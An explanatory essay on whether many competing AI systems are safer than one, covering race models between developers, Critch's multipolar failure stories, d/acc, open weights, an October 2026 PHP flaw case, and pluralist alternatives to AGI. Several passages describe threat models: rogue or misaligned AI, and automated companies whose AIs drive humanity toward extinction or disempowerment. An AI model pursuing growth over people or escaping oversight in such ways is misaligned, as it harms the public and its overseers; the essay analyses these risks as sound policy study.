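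In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that people rarely solve hard problems without feedback. Alignment researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to align GPT-4 without seeing it or its predecessors, but a few years of trial and error produced methods that work reasonably well. People would get only one attempt at aligning a single all-powerful system. If there are many systems, people can learn from the first failure and do better with the next one. The other systems could also contain a rogue AI, much as societies contain criminals, provided that attack isn't much easier than defence.

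Millidge also expects weaker systems to combine against a leader, as players do in strategy games. A system twice as strong as each of its four rivals could beat any one of them, but the four together would be twice as strong as the leader. They would lose this advantage if the leader's strength doubled while theirs stayed the same, so they would have to combine before then. Millidge thinks a lone winner is fairly unlikely, partly because training a new model takes three to six months. A company with a three-month lead could therefore train at most one successor before its rivals caught up with its starting point. This estimate would be wrong if AI learned to improve itself without retraining, which Millidge considers plausible.

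Having many systems also creates a problem, because competition can reduce the influence of those with good values. Suppose two AI systems start with equal resources. One puts everything into growth and doubles every year, while the other devotes a tenth of its effort to helping people and grows only nine tenths as fast. After 50 years, the first is 32 times as large, and the helpful system's share of their combined resources has fallen from half to 3%. A much smaller share of resources then goes to helping people, even if neither system's values change.

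### More competitors, less caution

So far we have assumed that the number of systems doesn't affect the chance that each one is aligned. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) considers what happens when competition affects how careful developers are.

In the model, n teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so it considers a rival's success as good as its own when e is 0 and as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

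Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. It also makes its own AI more dangerous, which costs ε/n, because it has a one-in-n chance of being the winner. The gain and the cost balance when

s = μ / (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, teams take full precautions. With more teams, each has less to lose by cutting corners, because its own AI is less likely to be the one that matters. With μ at 2 and e at 1, the model gives these chances of disaster:

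| What each team knows | 2 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this example, more information makes the race more dangerous, because a leader that sees a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. A team with no information has no particular reason to do that.

Extra teams reduce the danger, rather than increase it, if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks here, and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak.

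Reducing hostility (e) can help as much as reducing the number of teams (n). When nobody knows anyone's capability, s depends on e × n, so halving either has the same effect. With five teams and μ at 2, halving e cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. Anything that gives the losers a share of the winner's success, such as a windfall clause or investors who own stock in every company, would lower e.

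Combining this model with the earlier arithmetic weakens the case for many systems. Suppose that μ and e are both 1, so that s = 1/n, that every developer eventually builds an AI, and that one safe AI is enough to protect everyone. A lone developer takes full precautions and succeeds. With two developers, each AI has a 50% chance of being safe, and the chance that at least one is safe is 75%. That chance falls to 67% with five developers and 64% with 20, because the extra attempts don't make up for the lower safety of each AI.

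This combination is probably too pessimistic. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI determines the outcome, so a team that comes second gets only what it gains from its rival's success. If several systems could survive, a developer would lose much less by finishing late and would have less reason to skimp on safety. The case against many developers therefore depends partly on assuming a single winner.

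### When firms race towards a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that must divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, and safety makes a catastrophe less likely. In the model, if a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

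When more than a critical number of firms compete, they keep racing even though building AGI has a negative expected value for the winner. Suppose the winner gains 10 if AGI goes well, every firm loses 60 if it goes badly, and there is a 20% chance that it goes badly. The winner can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4. But a firm that stays out while a rival builds AGI can expect −12, because it faces the same risk of catastrophe with no chance of the gain. It would therefore rather race, even though every firm would be better off if nobody did. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar "suicide region" when the winner takes nearly all the gains and everyone shares the risk.

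The pressure to keep up with rivals could explain why company leaders warn about AI while spending billions on it. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita thinks firms may sincerely want regulation because common rules would relieve that pressure.

In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. If there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they put some of the extra resources into safety. With more firms than the critical number, it makes AGI more dangerous. Limits on chips could therefore backfire in an industry with few competitors, but the model doesn't establish whether today's industry has few enough for that to happen. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that merging firms can help in some circumstances, as can a cautious public project that encourages private firms to slow down.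 Such a project can help even though it adds a competitor, so competitors' goals matter as well as their number.

Two firms may be able to restrain themselves. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the risk of disaster depends on how far the most advanced AI is ahead of what safety research can handle. The leading firm advances a chosen distance beyond that limit, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. The following firm keeps racing until it draws level. The threat of an all-out race later can keep both firms to this arrangement without government involvement.

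But each firm has to see what the other is doing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a two-firm model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make such pacing harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues found almost the opposite, because teams in their model choose once and can't respond to one another. Real developers interact repeatedly, so the two-firm models are probably the better guide when companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish their loss curves. Armstrong's finding applies more strongly near the end of a race, when there is little time to punish a rival for cheating.

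### Failure without a culprit

If safety is calculated only from whether each AI system is aligned, a world where all of them are aligned counts as safe. The AI researcher Andrew Critch disputed this in 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which tells several stories in which humanity dies out without any single person or AI system causing it.

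A robust agent-agnostic process is one that continues in much the same way no matter which agents carry out its parts. Critch gives wars and economies as examples. If one company refuses to automate a profitable job, another will do it, so persuading or replacing any particular company changes little. In one of Critch's stories, automated companies trade with one another until they can operate without anyone outside their network. Competitive pressure keeps them producing, and they gradually use up things that people need and machines don't.

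AIs that each serve their owner faithfully can still leave every owner worse off, so a company with a truly aligned AI might not stop before harming its own shareholders. Suppose 20 owners each have an AI that can earn its owner 10 by doing something that costs society 40, split equally among the 20. Each owner bears only 2 of that cost and gains 8 overall, so each AI does it. When all 20 do, every owner earns 10 but loses 40.

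With three owners, each would bear more than 13 of the cost of its own action, so none would take it. Increasing the number of independent owners can therefore lead all of them to cause a harm that none would cause if there were fewer. Governments deal with ordinary pollution, which has the same structure, by taxing or banning it. That requires a government strong enough to regulate every owner and a rule that applies everywhere companies could move. Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment suggests that governments might come under the influence of the companies they need to restrain.

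### Making defence easier

The Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin has proposed a way to make a world of many AI systems safer, which he calls d/acc. The name is short for "defensive acceleration", though the "d" can also mean "decentralised" or "differential". Unchained quotes his complaint that both AI's critics and its enthusiasts have too many plans that give a small group "extreme and opaque power". He would instead speed up technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them. In an interview with Wiblin (2024), his examples included better vaccine platforms, air purification, open-source systems for detecting pathogens, and the satellite network Starlink.

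Such technologies would raise q, the chance that a few good defenders are enough. Clean indoor air protects people from a dangerous virus whether a terrorist, a misaligned AI or an accident released it, and nobody has to know in advance which AI systems to trust.

But some tools help attackers as much as defenders, and software that finds security flaws is the clearest example. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw on work by Garfinkel and Dafoe, who found that attackers tend to have the advantage when both sides invest little, but that defenders can gain it when both invest a lot. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and the attacker finds one at random. Fixing one flaw gives the defender a 1% chance of stopping the attack, and fixing 95 gives a 95% chance. Even then, an attacker who finds ten flaws will get in 42% of the time. If AI lets the defender find and fix all 100, the attacker will have no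 flaws left to use.

### Open weights

Releasing a model's weights is the most direct way to spread AI. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) considered broader openness, with developers publishing their code and ideas as they go. He expected it to do good in the near term but worried about its effect on the final stage of a race.

If everyone has the same algorithms, the leader's advantage shrinks, and so does the time it can spend on safety without losing first place to a less careful rival. A close race also rules out safeguards that make an AI much slower. The more competitors there are, the more likely at least one is to go ahead without the safeguards.

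Bostrom also doubted that many AI systems would protect people by keeping one another in check. Competition among members of our own species did little to protect the other human species that once shared the planet. Openness might even make the systems more alike, because developers who can copy a working design have less reason to invent their own, and every copy would share the original's flaws. Even if the systems differ, some technologies may favour attack so strongly that any large group of independent owners will eventually include one that causes a catastrophe. Bostrom's example is an engineered organism that is cheap to make but ruinously expensive to defend against.

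Openness also has benefits. It makes a small group less likely to control the future, and it lets outsiders check a developer's safety claims. Outside checks are particularly useful because developers can deceive themselves about safety more easily than about capability. It is obvious when a model can't write working code, but a hidden flaw may not show up in any test. Developers who expect to share in the results whoever wins also have less reason to rush, which means a lower e in the racing model. Bostrom thought openness about safety methods and goals was probably good, but that closer competition was, on balance, bad for humanity's survival.

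Who gains power from openness depends on whether ideas or chips are scarce. Suppose an AI requires three new ideas, and a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each in a given period. A group of ten has a 65% chance of finding each, so its chance of finding all three is about 275 times the lone researcher's. If others have published two of the ideas, the group's advantage falls to 6.5 times, so openness favours small groups when ideas are scarce. But if chips are the bottleneck, as they are now, openness favours whoever owns the most chips.

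Open weights differ from Bostrom's case in two ways. First, a finished model doesn't fully reveal how its developer built it, so releasing it probably helps rivals less than publishing the research would. Second, a release is permanent, unlike a model that a company runs on its own servers and can withdraw. People who have downloaded the weights can keep using them and can train away many of the safeguards. This permanence also protects users who run a model on their own machines from a shutdown like the one that affected Anthropic's customers in June 2026.

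### The PHP flaws of October 2026

An emergency in October 2026 tested how attack and defence compare when both sides have capable AI. On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, issued urgent fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI's and Google's models (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches...*, October 2026). According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026), word leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would strike before the fixes were in place. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October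 2026) reported no large-scale attacks.

The defenders did fairly well. They found the flaws first and published a fix that anyone could install, and after five days the feared wave of attacks had not appeared. This may be partly because some large sites limited access despite the drawbacks, so the fix alone might not have been enough.

In one sense, a single good defender was enough, because one team could find and fix a flaw for every website. But each owner still had to install the fix. A site that installed it within a day was safe from an attack that took five days to prepare, while one that waited a month was exposed for more than three weeks. An attacker needs only one such site to do some damage. The danger was also large because most websites depend on the same language, so having millions of different owners gave them little protection from a shared flaw.

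The case supports giving defenders early access to the best models more clearly than it supports either side of the dispute over open weights. Open-weight models were about six to seven months behind the best models in cybersecurity. If that lag held, anyone could have searched PHP for vulnerabilities with a free model as capable as October's best by about May 2027, and no company could have monitored or blocked the search. The auditors used that time well, and a shorter lag would have left them less of it. But volunteers who maintain small projects might have to wait for open weights before they could afford a similar audit.

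Software is also one of the easier things to defend, because people can copy a fix with almost no effort and install it in minutes. A new vaccine takes much longer to test, manufacture and give to billions of people. An open-weight model that helped someone design a dangerous virus would therefore be a much greater risk than one that found flaws in PHP, even if both were equally far behind the best closed models.

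## The pluralist alternative to autonomous general intelligence

In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) object to the goal of building AGI, while most of the debate is about who should build it, how fast and under what rules. The group includes the economists Daron Acemoglu and Glen Weyl, the political philosopher Danielle Allen, the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan and the sociologist James Evans. They think trying to build a machine that outdoes people and works without them is a poor use of computers, and that it leaves a few engineers making decisions for everyone else. Their objection would still apply if a single careful laboratory were building AGI without competitors.

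### From competition to centralisation

Siddarth and colleagues found three commitments in the stated aims of OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's AI laboratory. The first is competition with humans, meaning that a laboratory measures its progress by whether a machine can match or beat people. The second is autonomy, the aim of building machines that need no human input. The third is centralisation, in which a small group of engineers controls the money and the decisions. Siddarth and colleagues consider centralisation a practical result of the other two commitments, not a goal of the laboratories.

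They argue that if a laboratory gets credit for what its machine can do alone, help from outsiders counts against it. A translation program that consults a thousand bilingual speakers might serve its users better than one that consults nobody, but it would be a less impressive demonstration of machine intelligence. The laboratory therefore has a reason to put more money and computing power into the machine and to involve fewer people.

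Their most extreme example is Microsoft, which they say invested $1 billion in a single year, through OpenAI, in developing the language model GPT-3. OpenAI had about 150 employees, so this was about $6.7 million per employee. Siddarth and colleagues infer that few groups so small have ever directed so much capital. They add that Soviet investment in 1975 was roughly the same per employee of Gosplan, the state planning agency.

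The figures show that a small group controlled a lot of money, but not that pursuing autonomy was the reason. Training a large model takes many expensive chips and fairly few people, whatever the model is for. Siddarth and colleagues praise DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, because it does something people do badly and helps medical researchers. But it also came from a specialised team at a rich company, so a laboratory can stop competing with humans and still centralise control. The comparison with Gosplan also leaves out scale, since Gosplan's staff planned a whole country's investment while OpenAI's directed one company's research.

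The prediction of concentration has held up better than the explanation for it, as the founders' control of Anthropic shows.

Siddarth and colleagues also compare the laboratories' aims to central planning. Soviet planners couldn't see what was happening in every factory and town, so they aimed at crude targets, and much of the real decision-making happened locally anyway. AI developers have a similar problem with Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people optimise for it. Social networks that maximised clicks and comments, for example, ended up promoting outrage. An AI system that could read millions of local reports might know far more than Soviet planners did, which weakens this objection, but people would still have no say in what the system was trying to achieve.

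### Automation that gains little

Their economic objection is that machines close to human level are often the least useful. Suppose a company pays a worker $20 for a job, and the worker could earn only $15 elsewhere. If a machine does the job for $19, the company saves $1 and the worker loses $5, so together they are $4 worse off. If the machine does it for $2, the company saves $18 and the worker still loses $5, so together they are $13 better off.

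Acemoglu calls the first kind "so-so automation". According to Bloomberg's *How ‘Meh’ AI Could Cost Companies More Than It Saves* (2025), he worries about it more than about AI powerful enough to take everyone's job, which would at least make the economy far more productive. The objection therefore gets weaker as AI improves, but the question of who receives the $18 remains.

Technology displaces workers from existing tasks and creates new tasks that need them. Siddarth and colleagues cite research by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo showing that these effects roughly balanced in the United States from 1947 to 1987, but that displacement then sped up and new tasks appeared more slowly. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 50% to 70% of the growth in wage inequality to automation. Most of that automation involved older technologies, so their finding is evidence about the direction of investment more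 than about modern AI.

### Tools that extend cooperation

The alternative, "digital plurality", starts from the idea that intelligence is mostly a property of groups. Early humans with modern bodies improved their stone tools very slowly when they had no good way to share and store what they learned. A person today can design a bridge only because others worked out the mathematics, wrote the textbooks and tested the steel.

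Siddarth and colleagues therefore want technology that complements people, lets them help set its goals, and develops along many paths that can benefit from one another. They would fund many kinds of research instead of concentrating on general intelligence, pay communities for the data used to train models, and make companies report how their products affect the distribution of power. They regard safety rules and windfall clauses as useful but insufficient, and compare them to making the French aristocracy more diverse before the Revolution.

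One of their main precedents is Douglas Engelbart, whom Hanson used as an example of a project that failed to take over the world. Engelbart wanted computers to help people solve problems together. Future leaders of the research centre Xerox PARC watched the 1968 demonstration, PARC developed the ideas, and Apple brought them to a mass market with the Macintosh in 1984. For a pluralist this was close to a success, because the tools spread to everyone. (The money was less plural. The American military's research agency, ARPA, funded the network that became the internet.)

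### How Taiwan and Wikipedia work

Taiwan's experiment began after the student-led Sunflower Movement. In December 2014 Jaclyn Tsai, a government minister, attended an event run by g0v, a group of volunteer programmers who had worked with the protesters, and proposed a neutral place to discuss policy online. g0v's members and the government started the vTaiwan platform the following year, as Audrey Tang explains in *A Strong Democracy Is a Digital Democracy*. Tang later became Taiwan's first digital minister.

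People on vTaiwan use a program called Polis to write short statements and vote on one another's. Polis groups people who vote alike and shows which statements have support in every group. Suppose 900 supporters of Uber and 100 taxi drivers take part. A statement that all the supporters like and all the drivers reject gets 90% of the vote, while one that 80% of each group accepts gets 80%. The first statement would win an ordinary vote, but the second is a better basis for a compromise.

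In the 2015 debate over Uber, participants kept rewording their statements to win more votes. MIT Technology Review reports that they ended up with seven that nearly everyone supported, such as a requirement to register private passenger vehicles. Tang took these to meetings with Uber, taxi drivers and experts, and the government adopted similar rules. According to PDIS, Taiwan's Public Digital Innovation Service, hundreds of citizens agreed on rules for online liquor sales within a few weeks in 2016, after years of failed talks between business and social groups. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Trailblazers of Digital Participation* reports that a petition to make menstrual cups easier to buy gathered 6,100 signatures within two weeks on Join, the government's platform, and that the authorities approved the proposal in March 2017.

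The software was only part of the reason. The Computational Democracy Project notes that officials with the power to change a policy have to take part in vTaiwan, and that some stages happen in person. It also reports that more than half of Taiwan's people have used Join, though signing one petition involves much less than deliberating. Someone must also moderate the statements and decide how to group the voters, and *Sorting a Public?* examines how such choices contributed to the outcome of one vTaiwan debate.

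Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, other volunteers can reverse the change, and the site keeps every version. Siddarth and colleagues cite an estimate that Wikipedia, on a budget several orders of magnitude smaller than Google's, accounts for nearly half the value of all Google searches. The estimate comes from a study of Wikipedia links in search results. How often a link appears is a rough guide to its value, because some searchers would have found the answer elsewhere.

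Neither model does most of what people want AGI for. Wikipedia works partly because its articles are largely independent of one another. If volunteers write 200 articles and each has a 99% chance of being sound, about 198 will be. But if they write a proof with 200 steps, each depending on the last, the chance that the whole proof is sound is

0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.13

Careful checking improves those odds, and mathematicians do collaborate on long proofs, but they can't leave each step to whoever happens to come along. Wikipedia also collects published knowledge and does not accept original research.

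Taiwan's platforms help people decide what they want, not discover how to achieve it. How much protection taxi drivers deserve, for example, can't be proved mathematically. Deliberation could therefore guide powerful AI but not replace it. In 2023 Taiwan's digital ministry helped organise "Alignment Assemblies" to find out which AI risks worried the public most. According to Democracy Technologies, the plan was to share the answers with industry experts, which gives the public much less power than a vote on what companies may train.

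### From plurality to societies of agents

Weyl and Tang, in *Plurality*, turned these ideas into a book in 2024. They want technology to help people work together across social differences, and they place their approach between libertarianism and centralised control of AI. The mathematical idea behind it is supermodularity, which for two separate groups, A and B, means roughly that

value of A and B together > value of A alone + value of B alone

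Farmers who know which fields flood and engineers who know how to build drains might achieve far more together than either group could alone. The book also acknowledges the danger that groups that cooperate for a long time may become more alike, which leaves less difference to draw on later.

Jordan (2025), in *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI*, calls a language model a "collectivist" artefact because anyone who uses one is indirectly dealing with the vast number of people who wrote its training data. He thinks a market can be intelligent too, and gives the example of mice in a maze with 60 pieces of food on the left and 30 on the right. A lone mouse does best by always going left. But if 90 mice all go left, each gets two thirds of a piece and the 30 pieces on the right go to waste. If each mouse goes left two thirds of the time, about 60 go left and 30 go right, and each gets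 roughly one piece.

Jordan wants engineers to design for the whole group in this way, considering what people know and what they stand to gain. His example is a regulator that tests self-driving cars but knows less about them than the companies that make them. Suppose a test costs a company $1 million, approval is worth $10 million, and the test wrongly passes 5% of unsafe cars. The maker of an unsafe car can expect only $500,000 from taking the test, so it doesn't take it. If approval is worth $100 million, the maker can expect $5 million, so it does. A regulator that ignores how much approval is worth will therefore approve more unsafe cars than it would expect from its statistics.

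Jordan's other main example is a company that connects musicians, listeners and brands, and pays musicians when a brand uses their songs. It has signed more than 1.5 million musicians, and Jordan sits on its board. The musicians still depend on a platform that someone else controls, so the example is better evidence that such a market can pay people than that it spreads power.

James Evans has moved furthest from the 2021 position. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, call the idea of a single godlike machine "almost certainly wrong" and expect billions of people to work with hundreds of billions of AI agents. They would build institutions for the agents instead of aligning each one separately. A courtroom works because everyone knows what a judge and a lawyer must do, whoever fills the roles. Similarly, a labour department's AI could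 check a company's hiring system for discrimination, and a court's AI could check the government's.

Pluralists draw part of their evidence from the reasoning of individual models. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained to reason at length with similar models that weren't, on 8,262 problems. The reasoning models were more likely to ask themselves questions, change perspective and reconcile conflicting views. The researchers then found a pattern of activity in a small model that was associated with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". Strengthening this pattern while the model solved number puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, raised its accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and suppressing the pattern lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

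This is good evidence that something like an internal argument helps a model reason, but weak evidence that powerful AI needs a society of people, because the whole "society" was inside one model, which one company could own. Strengthening the pattern also made the model check its work more often, and the checking would help even if it had nothing to do with conversation.

### The critique of inevitability

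In December 2025 the magazine *Noema* published *The Politics Of Superintelligence* by James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork. He argues that AI companies benefit from making superintelligence seem inevitable. They predict it in five to 20 years, soon enough to justify huge investments but too far away for them to be held to account. Investors then provide money, researchers join the companies, governments hold back on regulation, and other kinds of AI research lose funding, all of which makes the prediction look better. Meanwhile, in his view, the public thinks less about warehouse workers whose every movement an algorithm directs and low-paid people who view violent material to train content filters.

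O'Sullivan offers alternatives that already exist on a small scale, including Indigenous groups' control over their own data and union agreements on the use of algorithms at work. He would also let citizens' assemblies decide whether a city may use facial recognition.

A company's motives for making a forecast don't show whether it is wrong. O'Sullivan points out that researchers have been promising human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the last century. That record was a good reason for doubt, but it is a much weaker one now. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (August 2026) reported that leading AI figures thought machines had begun to speed up their own development. Those people have a lot of money at stake, but we can check an AI's mathematical proof by computer without trusting whoever announced it.

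His claim that the outcome depends on political choices has held up much better. The export controls on Anthropic's models and Amodei's call for a slower pace show that governments and companies can change course. But countries acting together can sometimes avoid an outcome that any one of them would find very hard to avoid alone. The payoff tables for the race between the United States and China show this problem, and better public debate in one country doesn't remove it.

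### What the mathematical results change

In 2021, Siddarth and colleagues wrote that the promised systems had failed to appear. Since then, AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so it is no longer plausible that autonomous systems are an unproductive line of research. These results don't establish whether such systems will raise productivity across the economy, because a proof may take years to affect what anyone produces.

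A pluralist could reply that the Navier–Stokes run was social because the agents shared ideas, but the public had no part in the work. Although mathematicians everywhere can use the published proof, only OpenAI decides what the model works on next. This is the kind of concentration that worried Siddarth and colleagues.

### Replies from AGI's supporters

People can accept that intelligence is social and still want to build AGI. Weyl told a Harvard audience in November 2025 that corporations, democracies and religions are already superintelligent because they can do things no individual can (Harvard Gazette, *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, 2025). In *From AGI to ASI*, Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues (2026) take large human organisations as the standard that an artificial superintelligence must exceed, and list large groups of AI agents as one of four ways to reach it. They think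 the achievements of corporations show how much a machine might do and give no reason to stop developing AGI.

Critics can also question whether people will always improve the result. Suppose an AI system answers 98 of 100 medical questions correctly. A doctor who reviews the answers corrects one of the two mistakes but wrongly changes three correct answers, so together they get 96 right. The doctor might still be needed to explain the options or take responsibility, but a patient who mainly wants the right diagnosis would be better off without the review. Complementing people is a good aim only as long as they add something, or where their participation matters for its own sake, as in a vote.

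Supporters of AGI can also reply that if it could cure a disease ten years sooner, patients would lose a great deal by waiting for a method that involved more people. They can add that wide share ownership, taxes and open-weight models could spread the gains. Siddarth and colleagues doubt promises to share wealth after a few companies have accumulated it. Anthropic's listing gives their doubt some support, because the company sold shares to the public without giving up control.

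### Could a pluralist society hold out?

Siddarth and colleagues call the AI contest between the West and China false because both sides would end up with a technocratic elite in charge. Weyl compares it to a race towards a wall, in which the winner is the driver who swerves. The comparison works if AGI is a disaster for whoever builds it. But if a rival could build AGI safely and use it to coerce others, a country that dropped out would survive at the rival's mercy. The two political systems also aren't equivalent as long as voters in one can still remove their government.

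How long a country could hold out depends on how much its rival gains from AGI. Suppose two economies start at the same size and the pluralist economy grows by 2% a year. If its rival uses AGI to grow by 5%, the rival's economy will be about 1.8 times as large after 20 years. Countries live with larger gaps than that today. If the rival grows by 30%, its economy will be nearly 130 times as large, and it could probably outspend any defence.

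In the first case, a pluralist society could rely on allies, trade and good defences, and copy much of what its rival discovered. It could also run open-weight models, which in 2026 are only months behind the best closed ones. But then it would be using AGI that someone else had built, and would contribute by deciding what the AI was for and who could control it. In the second case, refusing to build AGI would be safe only if the rivals refused too.

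Taiwan already faces this problem. Its digital democracy is among the most ambitious in the world, and a much larger neighbour claims its territory. Taiwan also makes most of the advanced chips that AI companies need, which probably gives other countries a stronger reason to defend it than vTaiwan does.
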